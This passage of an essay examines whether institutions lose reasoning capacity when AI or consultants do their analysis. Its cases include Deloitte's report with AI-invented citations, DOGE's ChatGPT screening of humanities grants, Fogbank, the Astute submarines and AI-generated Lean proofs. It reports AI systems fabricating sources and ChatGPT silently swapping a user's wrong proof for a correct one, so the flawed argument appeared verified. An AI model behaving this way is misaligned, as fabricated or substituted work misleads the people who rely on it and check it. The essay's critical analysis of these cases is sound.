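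The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* contain the letters that followed. In August a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found many errors in the report. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. Deloitte said that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code. It demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte repaid it. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

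Deloitte also said that the corrections changed none of its findings. That may be true, because the reviewers could have learned most of what they reported by examining the system itself. In that case, the invented books never supported the findings and did little but make the report look well researched. Or Deloitte may have found real sources for the same points afterwards, which is a poor way to reach even a correct conclusion.

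The department had received the report without objecting to any of this. Its officials may have read every page closely but, like most readers, not looked up the footnotes.

South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026. News24 journalists had found that at least six of its 67 academic sources did not exist, and editors of the journals concerned confirmed this, according to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*. The minister responsible thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports a similar case at the European Union's cybersecurity agency, where researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect. The agency admitted that two of its 2025 reports contained sources invented by AI.

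*Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) concerned new conditions the department had announced for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Among other things, grant holders had to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. According to a declaration for the plaintiffs, five of the seven articles the department cited could not be found as cited, and two of those five seemed to be entirely made up. The federal judge in Washington called such references a hallmark of AI-generated text, but the plaintiffs had not proved that the department used AI. He suspended the new conditions while the case continues, mainly because the department had left them vague or unexplained and had ignored contrary evidence.

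In all these cases, people published text they had not checked, but that doesn't show they could no longer do the work. An official who cites a nonexistent study may know the field well and have been in a hurry, and Deloitte's staff could surely have formatted a footnote by hand. Academics also publish text they haven't checked. ABP Live cites a study in Nature that found at least one possibly invented citation in more than 2.5% of papers published in 2025, up from 0.3% the year before.

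The cases are also a skewed sample, because a report with genuine references and a conclusion that nobody had thought through would not have made the news. As models improve, they will presumably invent fewer sources, and readers will lose this warning sign whether or not officials have started to think harder.

### A decision in 120 characters

The cancellation of humanities grants in the United States comes closer to a decision without reasoning. In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, went through the grants of the National Endowment for the Humanities. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of the projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the prompt,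 which limited each answer to fewer than 120 characters, or roughly twenty words.

In May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the government's cancellation of more than 1,400 grants was unconstitutional. According to the Miami Herald's *DOGE slammed by judge for AI use in cutting $100 million*, a former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that the staff had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense.

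A report with an invented footnote may still contain a sound argument, but the twenty words were most of the argument, at least for the grants staff picked out this way. Careful reasoning still might not have saved the cuts, because McMahon also objected to their purpose and to DOGE's lack of authority to direct them.

The case is also a poor example of lost capacity, because the endowment's own staff still knew how to assess grants. Their recommendations were in the same spreadsheet as ChatGPT's answers. But the government gave the decision to the two DOGE employees running the review, who came from technology jobs and had little experience of government.

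### How often officials check

To learn how common unchecked text is, researchers would have to sample ordinary documents at random, rather than rely on scandals, and question the officials who signed them. Government trials of AI have often measured something easier, such as time saved. Britain's Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that 20,000 civil servants had tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant and said that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. These were the users' own estimates, and they don't distinguish time saved by writing faster from time saved by thinking less.

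Britain's Department for Business and Trade came closer to the question in an evaluation, also from 2025, when it asked staff whether they had noticed made-up information in the assistant's output. About a fifth had, and about two-fifths had not. The second group may have received accurate text, or may not have looked closely enough to find the mistakes.

### Governments that buy their analysis

Deloitte's client had paid someone else to do its thinking before any AI was involved. In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that states which keep buying analysis gradually lose the ability to do it. Organisations learn by doing, so when consultants do the work, officials miss the chance to learn from it. When the consultants leave, they take much of the knowledge with them. The department then has more reason to hire again, because it is less able to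 do the next job itself. Eventually too few of its staff know the subject for it to write a sensible contract or recognise a bad report.

Much of their evidence comes from individual cases and insiders' testimony. A British minister, Theodore Agnew, complained in 2020 that relying on consultants "infantilises" the civil service by depriving its brightest officials of the most demanding work. In a statistical study of 120 English hospital trusts over four years, Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) found that trusts that spent more on consultants tended to become less efficient. Several of the same researchers later found that using consultants tended to create demand for more of them, as Mazzucato and Collington's argument would predict.

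The causation may run the other way, because a hospital in trouble has more reason to call in consultants, and statistical adjustments may not fully correct for this. Efficiency is also a poor measure of whether managers can still reason for themselves. Hiring consultants is sometimes sensible, too. A department that replaces its payroll system once in fifteen years would waste money by keeping permanent staff who know how to do it, and its officials can learn from consultants if the contract makes time for that.

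Governments have also cut their own staff for other reasons. Australia capped the size of its public service for several years, and departments hired outsiders to get round the cap. According to a government audit, external labour cost A$20.8 billion in 2021–22 and supplied the equivalent of nearly 54,000 full-time workers, many of them contractors rather than consultants. In such a case, the cap may have caused the loss, and the outsiders may have filled the gap.

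The argument applies to AI with two changes. An AI system is much cheaper than a consultant, so departments are likely to use it for work they would never have contracted out, including the small memos on which junior officials learn. But an official can also ask it any number of follow-up questions at no extra charge, and may learn more from it than from a consultant's slides. Consultants can use AI too. If a firm's staff get parts of a report from a model, the department that buys the report may assume that the firm reasoned through those parts, and the firm's partners may assume that their staff did.

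### Unread reports before AI

Many official documents contained little thought even before language models could write them. In February 2003 the British government published a dossier on Iraq. Officials had copied much of it, including some typing errors, from an article by Ibrahim al-Marashi, a graduate student. An academic outside government noticed the copying, as in the Deloitte case.

Many other reports have had hardly any readers. Doerte Doemeland and James Trevino (2014) of the World Bank examined about 1,600 of its policy reports and found that nearly a third had never been downloaded. Some of these probably reached readers on paper or by email. Ministers in the past did not study every page either, so today's offices should not be compared with a past in which they did.

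These examples are a good reason to doubt that AI has caused a sudden break. They are less reassuring about the future, because an unread report could still be useful to the person who wrote it. An economist who spent six months on an irrigation study that nobody downloaded learned a lot about irrigation, and her colleagues could ask her about it. If a model writes the study in an afternoon and nobody reads it, the bank saves six months of her salary but has no one to ask, so it would do better not to commission the study.

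Cheap analysis may also let more people test a policy. A family behind the flood wall could never have afforded an engineer, but it can give the memo to a language model and ask what the recommendation depends on. The model would quite likely point to the margin. Yao accepts that AI can help people by producing counterarguments and putting expert language into plain words. The family would then know what to ask at the council meeting, but someone there would still need to be able to answer, and to tell a serious objection from a plausible but mistaken one.

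Outsiders found all the faults in official reports described here, and AI makes such checking easier. This may turn out to be the optimists' strongest argument. But the outsiders mostly caught errors they could spot without knowing the reasoning behind a report, such as citations of books that did not exist.

### Making people answer for what they sign

Disclosure of AI use is the easiest remedy to write into a contract. After Deloitte delivered a Canadian health report with invented citations, officials there began requiring bidders to list every way they intend to use AI, iAfrica reports. But in Australia, the department knew that Deloitte would use AI for one task, and the errors arose in two others. Even with a complete list, the department would not have known whether anyone understood the result.

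Written reasons are a stronger remedy, and American law already requires them in many cases, including when a federal agency sets policy. Courts then consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time. In the Hennepin case, the government's lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that not all teaching under the grants had to cover abstinence or body literacy. The judge replied that such qualifications might be sensible, but they came from the lawyer, not the agency. An agency therefore gains little by deciding first and looking for reasons after somebody sues.

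The rule was designed for when writing reasons took effort. A model can write them as quickly before the decision as after it, so the rule no longer makes it likely that an official had to think. The rule is still useful because opponents can check what the agency wrote, as they did with the seven articles.

Questioning people in person is harder to evade. One commenter under Schliesser's post pointed out that a ruler who can't follow what his bureaucracy does can at least send an auditor afterwards to ask officials why they acted as they did. In the humanities case, the ACLS, an association of scholarly societies that sued over the grants, has published a spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers and videos of testimony. Only the employee himself could add that he didn't know what ChatGPT meant by DEI. It took a lawsuit to get him to say so, and the ruling came more than a year after the government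 had cancelled the grants.

An office could ask similar questions before anyone signs, as a short version of the flood-wall engineers' test. The director might ask the adviser how high the wall should be for a river level of 4.1 metres and, if she says 4.7 metres, why the margin stays the same. Yao recommends that students defend their work this way and write short notes on where they changed course or rejected a suggestion. He is sceptical of making people hand in every prompt, because nobody reads what they hand in.

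Questioning people about their memos need not take much time. If a department produces 1,000 memos a year, twenty minutes of questions on each would take 333 hours. Questions on a random sample of 50 would take about 17 hours, and everyone would still know that they might be questioned. Some people who understand their subject will do badly because they are nervous or speaking a second language, and giving them time to prepare helps. Some who don't understand it will speak well enough to pass, and asking them about a changed case helps to prevent that.

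Yao also proposes that institutions write a "capacity impact statement" before they hand a type of work to AI. It would record what the old way of working taught people, who still needs that ability, how they will keep practising it, and what sign of trouble would lead to a review. For the flood memos, the town might decide that an engineer must derive one wall height a year by herself, and that it will reconsider its use of AI if she can't. Yao does not claim to have tested the idea, and institutions could easily end up having a model write these statements without anyone reading them.

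Oral questioning works only if the person asking can judge the answers, and no procedure removes that limit. A director who knows nothing about flood margins will accept any confident reply, so a department that wants to examine its advisers has to employ, or be able to borrow, someone who could have done their work.

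## Whether lost reasoning can be recovered

If nobody left in a department could do its advisers' work, the department has to train someone, borrow someone or work the subject out again from scratch. Premise 5 is that people cannot do any of these quickly enough when they need to. Some of the best evidence comes from weapons programmes, because governments stop and restart them and auditors report on the ones that go wrong.

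### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed to make Fogbank for the first time since the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and the old facilities were gone except for a small pilot plant.

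NNSA knew all this at the start, listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan. A new plant would open in March 2005, leaving two years for practice. Meanwhile, staff would relearn the process in the pilot plant, and NNSA would consider a substitute that was easier to make.

The plant opened about a year late, partly because NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. Work in the pilot plant stopped for a time after 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons. NNSA had shelved the substitute for Fogbank in 2000, partly because it was confident it could make the material again. NNSA's review of another warhead programme lists "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong.

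In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to the production problems and $23 million to the substitute. The other $24 million, about a third of the total, kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby while NNSA recovered the lost capability. That included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

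The Los Alamos laboratory described the solution in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* emphasizes the role of an impurity. Fogbank's properties depended on it, but the first makers had not known that. Historic Mysteries, a popular website, adds that modern cleaning processes had removed the substance that produced the impurity. The details are secret, so outsiders can't check these accounts. If they are right, the new makers failed because their process was cleaner than the original one.

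Fogbank's first makers didn't know the role of the impurity, just as nobody had known why the navy's lemons worked, so even a full record of their beliefs would have left it out. NNSA ended up understanding the material better than its inventors had. It told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the new Fogbank was as good as the original, if not better.

Some critics deny that missing expertise was the main problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads GAO's findings as evidence of terrible management, and the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also thinks NNSA managed the production badly. These critics had a political reason to blame management, since supporters of a new warhead had used the Fogbank trouble to argue that old warheads could not be maintained for ever. But GAO's account partly supports them. The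 plant was delayed by a year, almost exactly as long as the programme, so NNSA might have delivered on time despite the lost knowledge if it had kept to its plan.

### Uninventing the bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh thought a similar loss could affect nuclear weapons as a whole, and they hoped it would. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that designing a bomb requires tacit knowledge as well as physics. The world could partly "uninvent" the bomb if designers die without training successors, because later designers would have to reinvent much of the craft even though the textbooks survive.

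No country is known to have completely lost the ability to build nuclear weapons and then regained it, so MacKenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence comes mainly from countries that tried to copy a bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. When the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, he had to explain why he wanted so many. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that he eventually needed many times that number.

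The British had an even better start, because some of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos and could write a manual from memory. But their intended copy took five years and turned into a different design. The explosive blocks that shape the blast kept shrinking unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 the British expected their whole atomic research centre to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the atomic programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

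These cases make the craft seem slower to learn than it is, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium. MacKenzie gives three further reasons for caution. People who know that a bomb is possible will pursue one with more confidence, the nuclear power industry teaches some of the same skills, and a country content with a crude weapon might take a much shorter route. The first tests in the countries that followed the United States also all seem to have worked.

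Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in the 1960s in which the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists to try to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The laboratory chose them because they knew nothing about such weapons. By 1967 they had a design that its experts considered credible. They did not have to build it, so they never had to deal with explosive shrinking in its mould. The reasoning behind a bomb therefore seems fairly easy to rebuild for people with a good education in physics, and making the bomb seems harder.

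Weapons designers also had a small lapse when the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Senior staff left, and those who remained relied more on computer programs. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to believe the programs were "absolutely true". After testing resumed, an explosion showed that the designers had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on warheads.

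They could discover the mistake because they could detonate a nuclear bomb, which the United States has not done since 1992. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) describes scientists trying to train successors to maintain weapons they cannot test, and to make sense of data from the 1950s and 1960s stored in filing cabinets. Coggeshall (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Archive*, describes hundreds of boxes of notebooks, procedures and drawings from Rocky Flats, the plant that made most of the plutonium cores. But somebody still has to judge whether an old result applies to an ageing warhead. At a Los Alamos discussion in 1993, one participant expected "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", a troubling example of premise 4.

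### A submarine after a long gap

Britain could design nuclear submarines before it let much of that ability go. Work on the Astute class ran into trouble almost 20 years after the previous class, Vanguard, was designed. Employment at the shipyard in Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Many designers had retired or changed careers, and suppliers had left the business. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four, because it wanted the contractor to take responsibility for the design. In 2011 the American research institute RAND published a history of the programme for the ministry.

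The 1997 contract paid the builder partly by the volume of pipe, cable and ventilation it had installed. The builder therefore installed them before the design was complete, earned its payments, and later had to rip some of them out. The contract's measure did not count this removal as a setback, and without a proper master plan nobody could see the real position. It emerged only in August 2002, more than five years after signing, that the programme was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

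The ministry had expected three-dimensional design programs to save labour, but they made things worse. They needed extensive changes before anyone could use them for a submarine, and few British designers had experience with them. When construction began, the yard had few finished drawings.

Britain recovered with help from about 100 designers and managers at Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, beginning in 2003. About a dozen moved to Barrow and the rest worked from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard to fit out hull sections while the sections stood on end. The first submarine joined the navy in August 2010, 57 months late. By then the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original contract price.

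Nobody can say how much of this the gap caused, because the yard also changed owners three times in less than five years, the main contractor had never designed a submarine, and inflation was higher than the contract assumed. RAND faults the ministry and the contractor for not anticipating the gap's effects or allowing time and money to rebuild the skills, but it doesn't conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap. NNSA did anticipate its own loss, but failed to protect the time it had set aside.

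### Paying people to stay in practice

Electric Boat could help because the United States had kept ordering submarines. In the 1990s the navy planned to stop building the Seawolf class, but Congress paid for a third Seawolf submarine, partly to keep the yard working until the next class was ready. Such an order keeps shipbuilders in practice as well as producing a ship.

Paying 200 designers £100,000 a year each through a ten-year gap would have cost Britain £200 million, much less than the overrun on Astute. But this comparison makes the policy look better than it is, because the overrun had other causes too and designers need real projects to stay in practice. Building an occasional submarine costs far more than running a design office. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, recommends that the industry also record and teach the lessons of past programmes when there is no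 work. That is cheaper, but it mainly preserves what people can write down.

The Ise shrine in Japan is the best-known example of production that continues partly to preserve a skill. Carpenters rebuild its wooden halls every 20 years, so a carpenter who helps as a young man can direct the work in middle age. The most recent rebuilding, in 2013, cost more than 50 billion yen. The arrangement failed once, during a long period of civil war, when the inner shrine went without a full rebuilding from 1462 to 1585. Nobody who had worked on the previous rebuilding was alive when the priests resumed, but other carpenters in Japan had continued to build in wood.

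### A proof that few people can check

The classification of finite simple groups is a different kind of case, because a mathematical proof is supposed to consist entirely of written reasons. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

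About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in several hundred articles that run to more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on one class of groups without finishing. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre recalled in a 2003 interview that when he asked specialists about this, they told him it was not a gap, only something that nobody had written up. Other mathematicians used the theorem in the meantime. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing part in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages.

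Nobody had completed the missing part of the proof, so it had not been lost. The rest of the proof could be lost, however. Its articles are long and technical, they rely on one another, and some contain small errors that an expert can repair but a newcomer may not recognise. The experts are old, and few young people entered the field after 1983 because its main problem seemed to be solved.

William Thurston's "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) describes how mathematicians abandoned a field he was working in. As a young man he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Mathematicians then advised their students to avoid the subject because they thought he was solving its remaining problems, and within a few years most people had left it. He thought plenty of interesting questions remained. He also blamed his own papers, which only readers who already shared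 his background could follow.

Gorenstein began rewriting the proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon in the 1980s. They wanted a shorter version in one place that a well-trained newcomer could read from beginning to end. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the first volume appeared two years later. By 2023 there were ten, with more to come, and a younger mathematician, Inna Capdeboscq, had joined as an author. The project costs very little compared with a submarine, but it has taken up most of several careers. It is possible because some of those who made the original proof have lived long enough to explain it. They can also plan better this time because they know what the list contains.

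### What kind of loss each case was

None of the four cases is a clean example of people losing reasons they once had. NNSA had lost a skill and most of its records, but the reason it most needed had to be discovered for the first time. A country that gave up nuclear weapons would probably keep its theoretical knowledge of the physics but lose the practical skill of building them. Britain lost some of both kinds of knowledge when it lost its submarine designers, and the ministry also lost the people who could have recognized that a half-finished design was in trouble. The group theorists still have nearly all their reasons on paper but are running short of people who can follow them.

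The cases therefore support premise 5 only indirectly. They suggest that people who lack a skill or readers need years, sometimes decades, to recover, even with plenty of money or talent. They also give some evidence that people recover faster when they lack only the reasons, as the three physicists at Livermore did. But those physicists worked in a field that thousands of other people still taught. A microbiologist with a few textbooks would probably need days to work out the reasons for the health office's seven-day rule. If universities had stopped training microbiologists, the office would face a problem more like the group theorists'.

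Physical tests helped the engineers greatly. A bad batch of Fogbank fails an inspection, and a pipe in the wrong place blocks another pipe. Few policies fail so clearly, so a ministry that had lost the reasons for a policy might not realize there was anything to recover.

For the same reason, these cases are a poor sample. GAO wrote about Fogbank because a warhead was late. If people never notice that they have lost the reasoning behind something, nothing prompts an audit or a case study. If they notice but give up, they may leave only a few memos. Easily fixed losses also go unreported, such as when an engineer forgets how to derive the height of a wall and looks it up. The known cases are mostly losses that were expensive but were repaired, so counting them can't show how often a loss is permanent.

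### When only the form survives

Samo Burja, who writes about how institutions rise and decline, distinguishes living traditions of knowledge from dead ones in "On the Loss and Preservation of Knowledge" (2018). He calls a tradition living if its members pass on their understanding, and dead if they pass on only its outward forms, such as its texts and ceremonies. Members of a dead tradition may be sincere and hardworking. They hold the right titles, quote the right books, and judge newcomers by how well they do the same. They can't tell that anything is missing, because noticing would take the understanding they lack.

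Two eleventh-century scholars came close to this condition, although they at least noticed it. Around 1025, Ragimbold of Cologne and Radolph of Liège exchanged letters about the statement that the interior angles of a triangle equal two right angles. They had found it in Boethius, a Roman author who had died five centuries earlier. Although they were among the more learned men in their region, they could not work out what an interior angle was. They had inherited the theorem without its proof or even the meaning of its terms, which left them far worse off than Husserl's pupils, who follow rules without insight.

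Burja thinks dead traditions are common in modern institutions. He argues from history and examples, and his distinction between living and dead traditions is easier to apply in hindsight than to a department working today. A tester could still apply it by giving the department a familiar problem with changed conditions, a test that Naur's second compiler team would have failed.

### Two ways a loss could become permanent

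In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies this fear to civilisation as a whole. He estimates that the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or ten years each. They had to, because written knowledge has no effect until someone learns it. Once machines can both store knowledge and act on it, people will no longer have that practical need to learn. Russell thinks that if a generation then stops learning, the loss will be very hard to reverse.

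Russell's argument depends on incentives more than on forgetting. Students see no reason to spend ten years learning what a machine will do anyway, and thirty years later few people are left to teach anyone who changes their mind. Acemoglu and colleagues' collapse threshold expresses a similar idea mathematically. Russell does not think engineers can solve the problem with better machines alone, and he calls for a culture that values autonomy and ability. He offers no evidence of how people would behave without a practical need to learn. Millions of people still play chess and study it hard, although machines have played better than any human for decades. It is less certain that enough people would study practical subjects such as drainage for pleasure.

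Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe another route in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argue that governments, economies and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's participation. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and willingness to fight has to keep them fairly healthy, educated and content. If AI systems do most of the work, generate the state's tax revenue and fight its wars, that pressure weakens, even if no machine ever tries to seize power. Losses of influence also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers may spend money to obtain laws that suit them, and the workers will have less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose their influence permanently.

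In this second route, as in Yao's capacity dissolution, the knowledge may survive among people who no longer have the power or a reason to act on it. The Astute programme was a mild case. RAND doubts that the Ministry of Defence could have done much even if it had known about the problems at the yard, because the ministry had given the contractor authority over the design. In 2003 the ministry took back some of the risk, took a larger part in decisions, and added about £430 million to the contract. It could do so because it was still the customer and had the money.

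The remedy depends on which route a society is on. Training more engineers doesn't help a town whose council can ignore them, and a law that lets residents challenge the wall does little if no one can work out how high it should be. Each problem can also make the other worse. For example, if nobody acts on what engineers say, fewer people will become engineers.

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with historical comparisons, such as states that depend on oil revenue and pay less attention to their citizens. But Norway depends partly on oil revenue and still listens to its citizens, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. People who still have votes, courts and shares in companies when AI takes over much of the work might keep their influence in the same way. They might also use AI systems to detect early that they are losing it. Kulveit and colleagues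 describe a plausible mechanism for permanent loss but don't measure how strong it is.

### Books and rivals

The best objection to all of this is that societies have relearned a great deal. Ragimbold and Radolph's successors learned what an interior angle was. About a century after the two men's letters, Adelard of Bath translated Euclid's *Elements* from Arabic into Latin, and western Europeans could read the proof. Scholars writing in Arabic had taught from the book, corrected it and added to it, so the tradition was thriving in Baghdad and Toledo when it had nearly died out in Cologne.

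People can even learn a craft from a book if they are determined enough. In the mid-1800s, officials in Saga, a domain in southern Japan, wanted iron cannon to defend themselves against European ships. They had a Dutch manual on casting cannon but no one who had ever seen it done. They built a furnace from the manual in 1850, failed repeatedly, and succeeded within a few years. Saga's metalworkers already knew how to cast other things, which probably explains why the manual was enough.

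These examples strongly suggest that a loss in one society need not be permanent for everybody. They also show that relearning depends on other societies. Western Europe had neighbours who had kept the knowledge, Saga had a frightening rival, and Britain had an ally that had never stopped building submarines. If the loss happened everywhere at once, there would be nobody to borrow from. Such a loss becomes more likely if people all over the world hand the same work to a few similar AI systems. Even then, the libraries would remain, and a good library is a much better starting point than Ragimbold had.

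Relearning can also be very slow. In the roughly 600 years between Boethius and Adelard, almost nobody in western Europe could have rebuilt the proof. A historian can fairly call the eventual relearning a recovery, but a town that needs to know by next winter how high to build its wall has to find someone alive now who can work it out.

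## Whether machines can keep the reasoning for people

Perhaps the town doesn't need a living person to keep the reasoning. If an AI system can derive the height of the wall, explain each step and answer questions about it, the reasons seem no more lost than the contents of a library book that nobody has borrowed this year. This library argument is the strongest reply to the worry, because it grants that officials, programmers and students understand less than they did but denies that this matters. An AI system also has an advantage over a library, since a language model would have told Ragimbold and Radolph in a sentence what an interior angle was and then explained the proof.

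The argument attacks premise 6, that machines do not keep the reasoning adequately on people's behalf. It has four steps:

1. The system has the reasons, in the sense that it can derive the output from accepted starting points.
2. The explanation it gives matches those reasons.
3. People can follow the explanation and check it.
4. The system stays available.

Hila rejects step 1, arguing that language models only pass on information whose basis somebody established earlier. That fairly describes a model that answers the hotel's question from a microbiology textbook, but not one that proves a new theorem, which models now do fairly often. Mathematics is therefore the best case for the library argument. Mathematicians also largely agree on the starting points, and a computer can check every step.

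### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof. A program then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. If the proof passes, the theorem follows, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The theorem may still not match what its author meant. Suppose the town wants to prove that the river never rises above its 420-centimetre wall, and somebody writes in Lean that 420 − r is never negative, where r is the river's level in whole centimetres. Lean's ordinary counting numbers have no negatives, so 420 − 450 is 0 instead of −30. The statement is then true for every river level, even one 30 centimetres above the wall, and Lean accepts its proof at once. An expert would spot this quickly in one line, but perhaps not in a file where hundreds of definitions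 depend on one another.

A proof that passes Lean's check doesn't show that the explanation beside it is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that the proof had passed might conclude that his own argument was sound.

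A mismatch has also turned up in a far more important proof. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and it carries a million-dollar prize. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution in which the fluid's velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. Its model took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The result was a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean.

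Bastounis and his co-authors compared parts of the paper with the Lean proof. In one place, the paper controls a function with four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. In another, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

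The theorem is probably true, but the check doesn't cover the argument that people can read. In terms of the library argument, the system had a proof (step 1) and gave people an explanation that partly described a different proof (step 2). Bastounis and colleagues trace this mismatch to the way such systems revise their Lean code until it passes. Any valid proof of the theorem passes, so nothing forces the code to follow the original argument. Asking the AI to translate the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check the translation.

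AI can help with the checking, though. ChatGPT identified each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes, but the researchers had told it which passage they suspected, and they still had to compare the texts by hand.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model received roughly 4,000 problems and that most of the published results each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

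OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had ruined the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised another 14. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found only seven notable, and only one had a Lean proof.

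Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable. It is less certain that people can follow them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. When asked about one of the best-known results for the same article, ChatGPT called it a serious hallucination, so two systems from the same company had given opposite answers. To decide which is right, a reader needs a Lean proof or a competent mathematician.

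These are early impressions, and human proofs can also take years to absorb. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in three papers in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians needed about three years to write out the details. But OpenAI's 372 families would take one person about seven years at a week each, and no one is an expert in all those fields.

Heidari and Mohseni would give the checked results the same label as lithium, verified but not yet understood, and require any paper that relies on such a result to say so. This would at least record which parts of mathematics nobody can yet explain.

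### What people want from a proof

Mathematicians had this argument before, over the four-colour theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. If any maps needed five colours, one of them would have to be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest to need five colours, which meant that no map needs five.

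Anyone can follow the strategy, even though nobody could check all those cases by hand. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the original proof and gave up, but they were able to rebuild the reasoning. Their own proof used the same general method with only 633 arrangements.

In the 1994 essay that describes how mathematicians abandoned foliations, Thurston says the controversy showed that people wanted to understand a proof as well as know the result. He thought it had little to do with doubt about whether the theorem was true. He argues that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that theorems and proofs are a means to this. On that view, if nobody understands a library of correct proofs, mathematicians still have most of their work to do.

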